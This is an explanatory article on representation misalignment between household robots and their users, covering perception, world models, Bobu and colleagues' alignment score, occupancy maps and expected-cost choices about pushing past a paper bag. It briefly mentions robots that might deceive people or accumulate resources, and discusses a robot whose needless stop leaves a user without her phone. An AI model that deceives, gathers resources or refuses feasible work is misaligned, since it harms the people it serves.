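# Representation misalignment between household robots and their users

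## What a household robot's representation contains and how it can differ from its user's

A household robot moves around a home and handles objects, for example to fetch a phone or put dishes away. Its sensors collect far more information than these jobs need, so it keeps a much smaller set of information about the scene and the task, and acts on that. This smaller set is the robot's *representation*. According to psychology and neuroscience research cited in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), people similarly attend to what a task requires and often ignore the rest.

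*Representation misalignment* is a difference between the robot's representation and its user's that matters for the task. If a robot stores a mug's position to the millimetre while its owner knows only that the mug is somewhere by the sink, the robot can still bring the coffee, so that difference doesn't matter. A difference matters when it changes what the robot should do. The robot can then follow an instruction correctly, given the information it has, and still cause harm. Bobu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and defined misalignment mathematically, think designers should expect such mismatches by default. Nobody can list in advance every aspect of a task that some user will care about, and a network that has to learn those aspects from examples needs more examples, and more varied ones, than users can reasonably supply.

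### A paper bag and a bowl of soup

A user in her bedroom asks the robot to bring her phone from the kitchen. An empty paper grocery bag stands in the narrow hallway between the two rooms. She would nudge it aside with her foot, but the robot's depth camera measures a surface forty centimetres high, and the robot records an obstacle. The gaps on either side are too small for the robot, so it stops and reports that the hallway is impassable. Nothing has malfunctioned, and stopping would be right if the bag were a crate.

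Another user asks the robot to heat some soup that she left in the fridge in a stainless-steel bowl. The robot finds the bowl, carries it level, puts it in the microwave and starts it. It completes every step successfully, but the metal may spark and start a fire. The user knows not to microwave metal, but she didn't mention it because people don't normally think to say so.

Research papers describe cases similar to both of these. *The State of Lifelong Learning in Service Robots* (2020), a review, raises the question of whether a robot may push through a sheet of cardboard that has slipped off a shelf into its path. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) includes a plan for heating soup in which the robot puts a metal pot in the microwave and switches it on. A separate program that checks plans against written rules rejects this plan, and in the revised version the robot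 first pours the soup into a glass bowl.

### From camera image to movement

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to motion into four functions: perception, a stored state, a planner or policy, and motion control.

Perception turns sensor readings into objects. In *MessyMem*, Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues (2026) built a robot whose camera records colour and depth. One program outlines the objects in each image that belong to categories on the designers' list, and the robot uses the depth readings to work out where each outlined object is in the room. At this point, the robot represents the bowl only as a label, a shape and a position.

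The robot then adds the bowl to its stored state. For each object, Banwasi and colleagues' robot keeps an identifier, a position and a set of properties, such as whether it opens, how full it is or what it is made of. The entry for the soup might give its place in the fridge and its contents but leave the material blank. Many roboticists call this store a *world model*, meaning the robot's beliefs about what is in the scene right now. Others use the term for a learned network that predicts what will happen if the robot acts. Both are beliefs about the world, but a robot's beliefs about the present can be correct even when its predictions are wrong.

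The robot plans with an *action model*, which lists its actions, the conditions each one needs (*preconditions*) and the changes each one makes (*effects*). For example, putting the bowl in the microwave requires an open door and a bowl in the gripper, and the effect is that the bowl is inside. The model includes sparks as an effect only if somebody added them. In Banwasi and colleagues' robot, a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, picks the next action based on the stored entries, the current camera image, the request and the available actions. Because it also receives the image, it may register that the bowl is metal even if the stored entry leaves the material blank. Motion control then converts the chosen action into joint movements. At that level, the robot typically represents positions, speeds and forces, but not the soup.

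A robot can carry a bowl of soup across a kitchen in many ways, and it has to prefer some of them. A *feature* is one measurable aspect of a scene or movement, such as the distance to a laptop or the tilt of the bowl. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a common form in which each feature has a weight, the score is the weighted sum, and the robot estimates the weights from a person's demonstrations. If distance to the laptop is not among the features, no choice of weights will reliably keep the soup away from the laptop. A *policy* is the rule or network that turns what the robot observes into actions. Engineers can obtain one by maximising a reward function or by training a network to copy what people do.

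Newer systems merge several of these steps. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind pairs two kinds of network. A vision-language model observes the room, talks to the user and plans the steps. A *vision-language-action model*, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, carries them out. The model card for the planning half, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output and forbids its use in safety-critical work. In a network that goes straight from images to movements, the representation is implicit, so nobody can inspect it for a line such as "material: steel". Such networks can also rely on coincidences in their training data, as Bobu and colleagues warn, and then fail when the kitchen looks different.

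### Five kinds of difference

The robot's representation can lack an object, give an object a wrong property, lack a rule, predict an effect wrongly, or leave out something the user cares about. The distinctions between these errors are somewhat artificial, but they are useful because the errors need different repairs.

A robot's representation can lack an object that its user sees. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. In one case, a user wants to know why the arm cannot grasp a greenish cup. The robot has a green mug in its general database of object types but none in its world model of the scene, so a better camera angle may solve the problem. A pineapple is a harder case because the database has no such type. A representation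 can also lack a relation between objects. Tsai and colleagues imagine a desk lamp whose cord runs around the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that checks only the clearance between its arm and the pitcher can drag the pitcher off the table by moving the lamp, without ever touching the pitcher.

In the paper bag example, the robot finds the object and locates it accurately but gets a property wrong, treating the bag as solid. Looking harder may not help much, since Banwasi and colleagues count weight and emptiness among the properties that a robot has to learn by handling things, and this robot avoids touching the bag. The opposite error also occurs. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), on outdoor robots, notes that methods relying on shape alone can treat loose sand as firm ground, as well as mark passable tall grass as an obstacle. Temperature is even harder to judge by sight, since a hot glass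 may look just like a cold one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports a test in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and a safety program had to lift the pan before it overheated. The program failed in 85% of trials with an ordinary camera but succeeded in all 20 with an infrared camera added.

In the soup example, every fact the robot stores can be correct. It has stored that the bowl is steel and that the bowl is in the microwave, but it has no rule connecting the two. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of hazards for robots, includes a rule against switching on a microwave that contains a metal object, and rates a violation as severe. Applying the rule requires two stored properties, material and location, so a robot that has the rule can still start the same fire if it hasn't stored the bowl's material. That robot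 needs better perception, because adding rules would not supply the missing property.

A robot can also represent the objects, properties and rules correctly but mispredict the effects of its own movement. If the robot in the lamp example registers the cord and still pulls the pitcher down, Tsai and colleagues place the failure at a later stage, either in predicting the effect or in turning that prediction into a limit on movement. Some effects are hard to write down. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used the example of an open bag of sweets, which spills if someone lifts it too quickly by the closed end. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* directly measures such errors in predictive world models. A camera-only model put the chance of a spill below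 20% for more than half of the short movement sequences that ended in one. A model that also had touch sensing made that mistake once.

Finally, the representation may lack a feature for something the user cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a user who guides a robot to handle fragile objects with care, when the robot has no measure of fragility. Unless the robot can detect that none of its explanations fits, it will attribute her correction to something else. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* treats a missing feature as one of three possible faults in a feature set. A robot carrying coffee may have no feature for the laptop, it may have one for only the laptop when the user means all electronics, so that the phone gets wet, or it may steer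 around a bowl that nobody minds it passing. Bobu and Peng (2022) add in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that a feature can be present but badly learned, in which case the robot needs more examples of it, not a new feature.

### Clumsiness, bad intent and mistaken users

A robot that spills the soup because a finger slips has a different problem from one that puts a metal bowl in the microwave because it lacks the rule about metal. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a robot *should* do something from whether it *could*. One way to apply this distinction is to imagine both robots with perfect hands. The first would deliver the soup, but the second would still put the bowl in the microwave.

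Bad intent is also separate from representation misalignment. Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack its software, for instance by editing a warning sign out of its camera images. That attack gives the robot a false representation, but the remedy is security, since teaching the robot about signs won't help. Their "misalignment" is broader than representation misalignment. It includes offensive gestures and the possibility that robots might come to deceive people or accumulate resources in pursuit of their tasks, none of which applies to the robot with the steel bowl.

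The user's representation can also be the wrong one. If she mistakes the steel bowl for enamelled pottery and tells the robot to go ahead, the robot with "steel" in its records has the better representation. Besch and colleagues let users correct their robot. When it reports that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can object that it is closed, and the program overwrites the entry. This seems sensible for a drawer in front of her, but with the bowl it would copy her mistake into the robot's records. Besch and colleagues also allow for a *false divergence*, where the user asks why the robot cannot do something that it can in fact do. In that case, the error is in her mental model of the robot, not in anyone's beliefs about the room.

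When a robot and its user differ on a matter of taste, neither is wrong. Bobu and Peng contrast a person who wants coffee as fast as possible, even if some spills, with one who wants none spilled. A robot that rushes suits the first person but is misaligned with the second. The paper bag example is also partly a matter of taste, since some people save paper bags and would rather the robot didn't flatten them.

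### Physical and semantic safety

In robotics, safety has traditionally meant *physical safety*, which is the avoidance of collisions, falls and excessive force. Sinha and colleagues define it as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. Because engineers can write down such a set, they have good mathematical tools for avoiding it. *Semantic safety* depends on what objects are and how people use them. Sinha and colleagues' examples of semantic hazards are serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot cannot detect either hazard from positions and forces alone, and nobody can list all such constraints.

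Sinha and colleagues place physical and semantic hazards on a spectrum, on which a hazard is more semantic the more it depends on context and the longer the delay between the violation and the harm. The steel bowl is well towards the semantic end because it enters the microwave without touching the walls and becomes dangerous only once the oven is running. In the paper bag case, the robot meets the physical standard, since a stationary robot hits nothing, but the woman is left waiting for her phone. She may only be annoyed, but if she has fallen and needs to call someone, the robot's caution does real harm.

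Sinha and colleagues distinguish three levels of misalignment. In *reasoning misalignment*, the plan is wrong before the robot moves, as when it includes putting the steel bowl in the microwave. In *action misalignment*, the plan looks right but the movement violates what the user wants. In their example, a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips. The label identifies where the failure appears, but not its cause. The robot could have crushed the chips because it has no feature for fragility, or because it has the feature but moves clumsily.

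*Reasoning-action misalignment* is a disagreement between a robot's reasoning and its actions. For example, the planner outputs "pour the soup into a glass bowl", but the arm puts the steel bowl in the microwave. This can clearly happen in systems that pair a planning network with a movement network. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches where two such layers meet can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. They also count correct behaviour for the wrong reasons as reasoning-action misalignment. Suppose the robot does use a glass bowl, but only because it was closer to the microwave. The user concludes that the robot knows not to microwave metal, but it would use the steel bowl if that one were closer.

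## How the difference is defined and measured

A robot's representation and its user's are hard to compare directly because the robot receives depth readings and joint angles, the user sees and hears, and the two store information in different forms. Bobu and colleagues instead measure how well someone could reconstruct the user's representation from the robot's. Their score, ψ (psi), is higher the better the two match. If the score is low, the robot may misread its user's demonstrations, just as a robot with no measure of fragility misreads a correction about fragile objects.

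### The formula and its four requirements

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s}\lVert F^{T}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\rVert^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

In a situation $s$, or a short sequence of situations, the robot receives observations $o_R$ and the user receives $o_H$. The function $\phi_R$ turns the robot's observations into its representation, here a list of numbers such as feature values, and $\phi_H$ does the same for the user. $F$ is a matrix of weights that converts the robot's list into an estimate of the user's list, so each estimated number is a weighted sum of the robot's numbers ($T$ denotes the transpose).

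The double bars and the square give the sum of the squared differences between the guess and the true value of each of the user's numbers. The formula adds these sums over every situation, and "min" takes the smallest total that any set of weights can produce. This total is the *recovery error*. $\dim(\Phi_R)$ counts the numbers in the robot's list, and λ (lambda) is a penalty per number, which the designer sets. Both terms are subtracted, so ψ is never positive.

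The formula comes from four requirements, including these three. The representation should capture everything that matters for the task, which the recovery error measures. It should leave out what doesn't matter, so the formula penalizes each number in the representation. It should also take people little time and effort to teach, which is why $F$ is only a linear map. A robot that had to learn an arbitrarily complicated translation might need a huge number of labelled examples from its user, and Bobu and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps are a good proxy for simple translations.

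The fourth requirement is that people can interpret the representation. The formula has no term for this, but Bobu and colleagues argue that a representation that meets the other three requirements needs little more to meet this one. A robot with a good translation can show the user situations along with its own labels ("I think you can press this one"), as long as someone puts the labels into words or pictures she understands.

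### A worked example with four objects

Suppose the robot has to get past a box of glassware, an empty bag, a bag of eggs and a cushion. The user tracks two features. "Occupies space" is 1 for all four objects. "Can be pressed without harm" is 1 for the empty bag and the cushion, and 0 for the glassware and the eggs.

If a robot tracks only whether an object occupies space, its list is a single 1 for every object, which recovers the user's first feature exactly. For the second feature, any choice of weights gives the same guess for all four objects. The best guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 each time, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The penalty for tracking one feature is λ, so ψ = −1 − λ.

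A robot that also tracks whether an object can be pressed recovers both features exactly, so its recovery error is zero. The penalty for its two features is 2λ, which gives ψ = −2λ. This is the better score when λ is below 1, but when λ is above 1, the robot that can't tell eggs from a cushion scores higher.

The result therefore depends heavily on λ, which has no natural value. With eight objects, two of each kind, the first robot's error doubles to 2 while the penalty per feature stays the same, so the threshold rises from 1 to 2. Bobu and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 when they replotted data from two earlier experiments. At the scale of this example, that value would make the penalty for extra features almost zero.

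Bobu and colleagues found only three works that had measured anything close to the recovery error. All three used as their baseline a robot that keeps its raw observations and leaves a network to learn what matters. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) trained a compressed representation partly on human task data, and it matched the human one up to 60% better than raw observations did. In another 2022 paper, Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan had people teach the robot one feature at a time, cutting the error to a third. But the advantage shrank or disappeared when many of the features were noisy, for example because novices had taught them. In the third work, from 2023, human supervision also usually helped, except when there was too little of it. To replot the results, Bobu and colleagues used a known "true" user representation of one to four features, which nobody has for a real user.

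### Comparing judgements instead

Cognitive scientists can't directly observe how people represent the world. They typically treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behaviour, for instance by asking them which things seem more alike, according to *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in robotics.

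Their definition uses triplets of videos of a task. Call the videos $i$, $j$ and $k$. A representation $\phi$ implies a distance $d$ between any two videos, so it also implies an answer to the question of whether $i$ is more like $j$ or more like $k$. The definition collects every triplet in which $i$ is closer to $j$:

$$S_\phi = \{(i,j,k) : d(\phi(i),\phi(j)) < d(\phi(i),\phi(k))\}$$

Alignment means making the robot's set of triplets as similar as possible to the user's. The comparison uses only the judgements, so it doesn't require knowing how the user stores information, how many features she uses, or how to translate her representation into the robot's. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the robot reduced each image to 32 numbers. People presumably don't do this, but that made no difference to the comparison.

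The four objects can also serve as an example here, if each stands for a video of the robot pressing it. A user who is thinking about what she can push aside will say that the empty bag is more like the cushion than the bag of eggs. She can make eight such judgements about the four objects, and a robot that tracks both features agrees with all eight. A robot that tracks only whether things occupy space makes no judgements, because it represents every pair of videos as zero distance apart.

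The user's full set of triplets is infinite, so in practice the robot gets a sample. People also answer inconsistently, and Tian and colleagues allow for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons. It gives the probability that a person judges $i$ to be closer to $j$ than to $k$:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the collected answers as likely as possible. Tian and colleagues based a training method called RAPL on this approach and tested it in simulation with a simulated user.

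That test departed from the definition in that the simulated user ranked videos by quality rather than similarity. A video in which the robot breaks the glassware and one in which it squashes the eggs may be equally bad, so a ranking by quality would put them side by side even though the user dislikes them for different reasons.

The robot's representation is also hard to observe, since the same failure can have several causes. Peng (2023), in *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, worked with robots that learn directly from images and asked real users to diagnose their failures. The users identified the source of the misalignment more accurately with her diagnostic framework than by watching the robot's behaviour alone.

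### What the scores miss

The formula gives odd results for some robots. In the table below, every robot after the first records both of the user's features, some of them with mistakes.

| What the robot records | Recovery error | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Only "occupies space" | 1 | −1 − λ |
| Both features, correctly | 0 | −2λ |
| Both features, plus colour | 0 | −3λ |
| Both, but marks the eggs as safe to press | 2/3 | −2/3 − 2λ |
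| Both, but marks the cushion as unsafe to press | 2/3 | −2/3 − 2λ |
| Both, but with every "safe to press" value reversed | 0 | −2λ |

The robot that is wrong about the eggs gets the same score as the one that is wrong about the cushion, even though the first breaks the eggs and the second only takes a slightly longer route. The triplet definition has the same problem, because each robot reproduces two of the user's eight judgements. A designer could give harmful errors more weight, and Bobu and colleagues say that other distance measures may suit their formula. But someone would then have to decide in advance which errors are harmful, and that knowledge is much of what the robot lacked.

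The robot in the last row has recorded that eggs and glassware are safe to press and that cushions aren't, yet it gets a perfect recovery score. Its records still contain all the information, so the weights in $F$ can undo the reversal. Triplets don't reveal the reversal either, because it doesn't change which objects are alike. If the robot acts on its records as they stand, it will drive over the eggs. A good score therefore means that the user's representation can be recovered from the robot's, but not that the robot uses the information as she would.

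The linear map can also be too weak. Suppose the user tracks whether a microwave is "dangerous to switch on", which is true only when a metal bowl is inside. A robot that stores whether the bowl is metal and whether it is in the microwave has enough information to work this out, but no weighted sum of those two yes-or-no values can express "both at once". Across the four possible combinations, the best weights are one third each, which leaves a recovery error of one third. Whether this matters in practice depends on the network. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the computer vision models in one comparison matched human similarity judgements poorly without adjustment, and that a learned linear map could improve the match.

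Both definitions also treat the user as correct. If she thinks the bag of eggs contains bread rolls, and so believes it is safe to press, the robot that knows about the eggs scores −0.5 − 2λ, which is lower than the −2λ scored by a robot that shares her mistake. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may know more than its user, and suggest that it could teach her by showing labelled examples, or that the two could take turns correcting each other when neither has complete knowledge. The formula doesn't account for this, because it always uses the user's representation as the target.

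Most homes have more than one user. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot align with everyone's features combined, with each person separately, or with the combined set first and then each person. The combined set is longer, so the formula penalizes it more. Combining features also doesn't settle disputes. If one resident saves paper bags and the other flattens them, a robot that represents both preferences still has to choose which one to follow.

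Better alignment doesn't always bring better behaviour. In the research that Muttenthaler and colleagues review, vision models that recognise objects more accurately often agree less with human judgements. One study they cite found that models with very high or very low alignment learned new tasks from far fewer examples than models in the middle. If the same pattern holds for robots, a small improvement in alignment could make a robot slower to learn.

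### Is a separate alignment step necessary?

Bobu and colleagues argue that designers should align the robot's representation explicitly, before or alongside teaching it tasks. Their main reason is the risk, already mentioned, that a network relies on coincidences in its training data (*spurious correlations*). If every cushion in the demonstrations is grey and every bag of eggs is brown, a network can learn what to push aside from colour alone. It will make no mistakes until it meets a brown cushion or, worse, a grey bag of eggs. Networks that learn directly from images can need thousands of demonstrations per task to avoid this, and even then nobody can guarantee that the data represent the person who ends up with the robot. (A score calculated from those same demonstrations would miss the problem too, since colour recovers the user's second feature perfectly in all of them.)

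In simulation, Tian and colleagues compared their method with one that learned to predict the user's preferences directly from images. The direct method's network attended to irrelevant parts of the image, while the aligned network attended to the objects and the area where they belonged. However, the direct method also improved when it got twice as many preference comparisons, as one would expect if its main problem were too little data.

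On the other view, a network trained on enough varied data will form good representations without anyone specifying them. The best support for this comes from *generalist* robot policies, which a company trains once for many tasks and then runs in new homes. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including stationary robots and captioned web images. In three real homes that were not in the training data, the robot consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer.

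Researchers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the policy did about as well as one trained on the test homes. This is good evidence that varied data can make up for not having seen a particular kitchen.

This is weaker evidence that alignment arises without human guidance, because people had labelled the steps of every multi-step task in the robot data by hand, and experts had talked the robot through household tasks one step at a time. Those spoken instructions were only about 11% of the examples used to teach the robot which step comes next in housework, but removing them made it significantly worse. In effect, people were telling the network what mattered, although they weren't the people who would live with the robot.

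Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report a similar experience with the company's newer model. Adding more varied data alone did not work, because the model averaged different ways of doing a task and did none of them well. They therefore labeled each training episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then asked for high quality and no mistakes when running the robot. The model did worse on every task in the comparison without these labels. The version trained with them followed instructions of three to six steps much better than its predecessors in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms.

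One of their tests bears on spurious correlations. The training data included robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. A policy trained on such data will often ignore the user's instruction and repeat what was in the data, so Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge. They also asked it to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish. The new model did significantly better than earlier ones on both tasks, evidently because it relied more on the instruction and less on patterns in the training data. This is real progress, but the test measures only whether the robot follows instructions, not whether it can recognize what its owner wants to keep.

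Robot training may also erode the knowledge a model gained from the web. In *π0.5*, leaving out the web data made little difference to tidying but made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, so the web data probably supplied some of the robot's knowledge of objects. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several vision-language-action models on 50 simulated tasks and warn that training on robot movements can erode the original vision-language model's reasoning ability. Developers already take precautions. Black and colleagues kept web data in the second phase of training to preserve the model's general knowledge, and Ai and colleagues kept the training signal from the movement-generating part from altering the vision-language part.

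More data of the usual kind may not help with hazards, because most robot datasets contain only experts succeeding. A robot trained on them will see many examples of soup being heated but none of sparks. Sinha and colleagues argue that the range of the data matters more than the amount, and that it should include failures and dangerous events. Collecting examples of dangerous events could put people at risk. Ai and colleagues did include failures, but they describe mistakes like a missed grasp or the wrong step.

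The two sides have mostly measured different things. Work on explicit alignment compares representations with a short list of known features, usually in simple tabletop tasks. Work on generalist policies scores them on the steps they complete, so putting half of the dishes in the sink earns about half the points, and passing too close to a laptop on the way need not lower the score. Varied data seems to give robots much of the common knowledge they need to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, but there is much less evidence that it captures what a particular user cares about. Black and colleagues say that their model handles only fairly simple requests, and that more complex preferences would require more detailed annotation.

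Researchers might settle the question with *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to find out which parts of a network's internal activity correspond to which concepts. If they could find the concept "can be pressed without harm" inside a generalist policy, they could check whether it had emerged from data alone. The map $F$ in Bobu and colleagues' formula is close to an existing interpretability tool, the *linear probe*, which predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the network's activity. Sinha and colleagues describe such work on robot models as growing but still at an early stage. As in the case of the reversed records, finding a concept in the network wouldn't prove that the robot acts on it. Researchers would also have to change the activity and see whether the robot then treats the bag differently.

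## Wrong beliefs about objects: the crushable bag

The robot in the hallway treats the paper bag as solid because its *occupancy map* marks each region of space only as free, occupied or unknown. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes proposed such maps in 1985, and robots still commonly plan their routes with them.

### From depth readings to a map

A depth camera measures a distance for every pixel. If the robot also knows the camera's focal length, it can work out where each measured point lies and how large an object is. Xi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Path-Creative Navigation*, estimate an object's width this way:

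$$w = \frac{(u_2-u_1)\,z}{f}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the pixel columns of the object's left and right edges, $z$ is its distance and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the bag spans 90 pixels at a distance of 2 metres and the focal length is 600 pixels, the bag is 30 centimetres wide.

The robot then places these points on a grid laid over the floor. According to ROS's *costmap 2d*, the documentation for a mapping package in a popular open-source robotics toolkit, the robot marks the cell where each line of sight ended as occupied. It clears the cells that the line crossed, because an object there would have blocked the view. Cells that no reading has reached stay unknown. The software then flattens each vertical column onto the floor plan, so an occupied cell gets the same value whether it holds a table or a shoe.

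With cells 5 centimetres wide, the bag becomes a block about six cells across. The camera gets no readings from inside it, because every line of sight ends at the paper. In this kind of map, "unknown" means that the robot can't tell whether a space is occupied, and no value exists for an object whose contents are unknown. Some occupancy maps store a probability in each cell, but a value of 0.99 only means that the robot is almost certain something is there, whether that is paper or brick.

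### From the map to a route

To plan a route, the robot needs to know where its centre can go without its sides hitting anything. The ROS code therefore gives each cell a cost. A free cell costs 0 and a cell containing an obstacle costs 254. A cell costs 253 if it is so close to an obstacle that a robot centred there would certainly hit it. Further out, the cost falls with distance:

$$\text{cost} = 252\,e^{-k(d-r)}$$

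In this formula, $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $r$ is the robot's radius and $k$ sets how quickly the cost falls. The obstacle adds no cost beyond a distance that the designer chooses. The example settings in Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, the documentation for a newer navigation package, use a radius of 0.22 metres and $k = 1$, so a cell 0.4 metres from an obstacle costs about 210. The planner rules out routes that would certainly cause a collision and chooses the one with the lowest total cost from the rest.

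Suppose the hallway is 1 metre wide and the bag stands in the middle, leaving a 35-centimetre gap on each side. Even midway between the bag and the wall, the robot's centre would be only 17.5 centimetres from each, which is less than the robot's radius. Every cell across both gaps therefore has a cost of at least 253, and the planner finds no route.

A crate of bricks with the same outline as the bag would produce the same points, occupied cells and costs. A sharper camera or a finer grid would trace the outline more precisely, but wouldn't distinguish the bag from the bricks. Nav2's default map combines a fixed floor plan, obstacles detected by the sensors and the extra cost around obstacles, none of which records softness. Designers can add other layers, including ones based on an AI model's output, but they need a reliable source of information about softness.

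### Too solid or too soft

If a robot treats soft objects as solid, it stops or takes needless detours. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) reports tests of a robot that used a laser range finder to avoid obstacles. In tall grass, the robot turned a full circle on the spot, found no gap and determined that it was trapped. On another run, it took a detour around a few strands of grass.

Letting the robot push through anything that looks like a bag would prevent this, but then it would also push through a bag of eggs. The same mistake can happen when a robot grips or lifts something. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University compares lifting a closed, rigid box with lifting an open or soft container that has something in it. The robot may make the same movement in both cases, but it is likely to crush or spill the contents only in the second.

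### When pushing through is worth the risk

Suppose the direct route through the bag costs 3, a detour costs 9, and damaging hidden contents costs a further 100. Let $p$ be the probability that the bag is harmless to press. Pushing through then has an expected cost of $3 + (1-p)\times 100$. This is less than 9 only if

$$(1-p)\times 100 < 6,$$

so $p$ must exceed 0.94. A robot that is 90% sure the bag is harmless should take the detour, because pushing has an expected cost of 13. If it is 97% sure, pushing costs 6 and is the better choice.

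If the detour passes a hot stove, with a 2% chance of an accident that carries a penalty of 500, the detour's expected penalty rises by 10 to 19. Pushing is then better if $(1-p)\times 100$ is below 16, so $p$ only has to exceed 0.84. The robot that is 90% sure should now push through, although it has learned nothing new about the bag. If the stove added more than 94, pushing would have the lower expected penalty even if the contents were certain to break, and the robot would do better to ask for help.

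The answer also depends on what the user would lose. If the worst outcome is a squashed loaf of bread, with a loss of 10, the threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.4. If it is a crushed family heirloom, with a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.994. A robot that estimates the contents well can therefore still choose wrongly if it misjudges how much the user values them.

An ordinary occupancy map cannot represent $p$. If the bag is marked as an obstacle, the robot cannot push it, however likely it is to be empty. Deleting the bag from the map has the same effect as setting $p$ to 1.

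The robot may also be able to test the bag before it decides. If a gentle prod costs 1 and always reveals whether the bag is harmless, the expected cost of prodding first is $1 + 3p + 9(1-p)$, or $10 - 6p$. Prodding first is better than the detour that passes no stove when $p$ is above about 0.17, and better than pushing straight through when $p$ is below about 0.99, so the robot should check for most beliefs about the bag. However, if the prod has a 5% chance of breaking fragile contents, prodding is better than the detour only when $p$ is above about 0.55.

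### Estimating what the camera can't see

A robot can guess an object's hidden properties from its appearance. A sagging bag is more likely to be empty than a bulging one, and a network can learn to estimate weight from photographs. But these guesses rely on what is typical, and two stiff paper bags can look identical when one is empty and the other has six eggs at the bottom.

Memory can help here. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid someone loosened earlier. Some ways of gripping the container are then unsafe, even if the lid looks closed. Similarly, a robot that saw its user put eggs in the bag could store that fact, but it would have no such record if she packed the bag in another room.

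Touch gives more direct evidence of stiffness. If the robot presses with 2 newtons of force and the surface sinks 4 centimetres, the stiffness is 2 / 0.04, or 50 newtons per metre. But the robot has measured only the part it pressed. The top of a tall bag is soft even if there is a wine glass at the bottom, and pressing further to find out may break the glass.

A trial push can help the robot estimate weight, but friction confuses the result. The force needed to slide an object across a level floor is

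$$F = \mu m g,$$

where $\mu$ measures friction, $m$ is the mass and $g$ is the strength of gravity. A force of 4.9 newtons could mean a 1-kilogram bag on carpet ($\mu = 0.5$) or a 2.5-kilogram bag on a slippery floor ($\mu = 0.2$). Lifting the bag avoids this problem, but the bag might tear or its contents might fall out.

Fragility is the hardest of these properties to measure, because the robot can learn exactly how much force an object can take only by breaking it. In practice it has to rely on experience with similar objects. After $n$ harmless pushes and no harmful ones, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the probability that the next push will be harmless as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The robot needs 15 harmless bags to get past 0.94. The formula also assumes that the next bag is similar to the earlier ones, so 15 bags of waste paper are poor evidence about a bag just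 brought home from the supermarket.

### Learning from contact

Kahn and colleagues let a robot learn from contact instead of relying on shape. Their 17-kilogram wheeled robot drove around largely at random for 42 hours, 34 of them in an urban area and 8 off-road. It labelled its own data, and off-road it recorded a collision when its motion sensors detected a sudden stop, because its laser would have counted grass as an obstacle. A network then learned to predict collisions, bumps and future positions from a camera image and a planned series of movements.

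Kahn and colleagues tested each method 25 times in each kind of terrain. In the urban area, both the learning robot and the laser-guided one reached the goal every time, but the learning robot had a smoother ride because it kept to paved paths. Off-road, the learning robot almost always reached the goal, while the laser-guided one sometimes would not move. This is good evidence that a robot can learn from experience that some obstacles are passable. However, the robot needed a lot of experience, which *W-RIZZ* (2024), a later paper on outdoor robots, attributes to the network having to learn both the terrain and how the robot moves.

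The method would be harder to use in a home. Kahn and colleagues assume that the robot can measure the events it needs to learn about, and that bad experiences are acceptable. A robot may not slow down suddenly when it rolls over a bag of eggs, so it might not label the event as a collision based on its motion sensors. It could then learn that a bag of eggs, like tall grass, is safe to drive over.

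### Pushing through clutter

Xi and colleagues tested when a robot should push things out of its way. Their humanoid robot uses an object detector to label boxes, cartons and chairs as movable and doors as things to open. People also count as movable, but the robot asks them to step aside instead of pushing them. It pushes an object only if it is in the robot's path and there isn't enough room to pass on either side.

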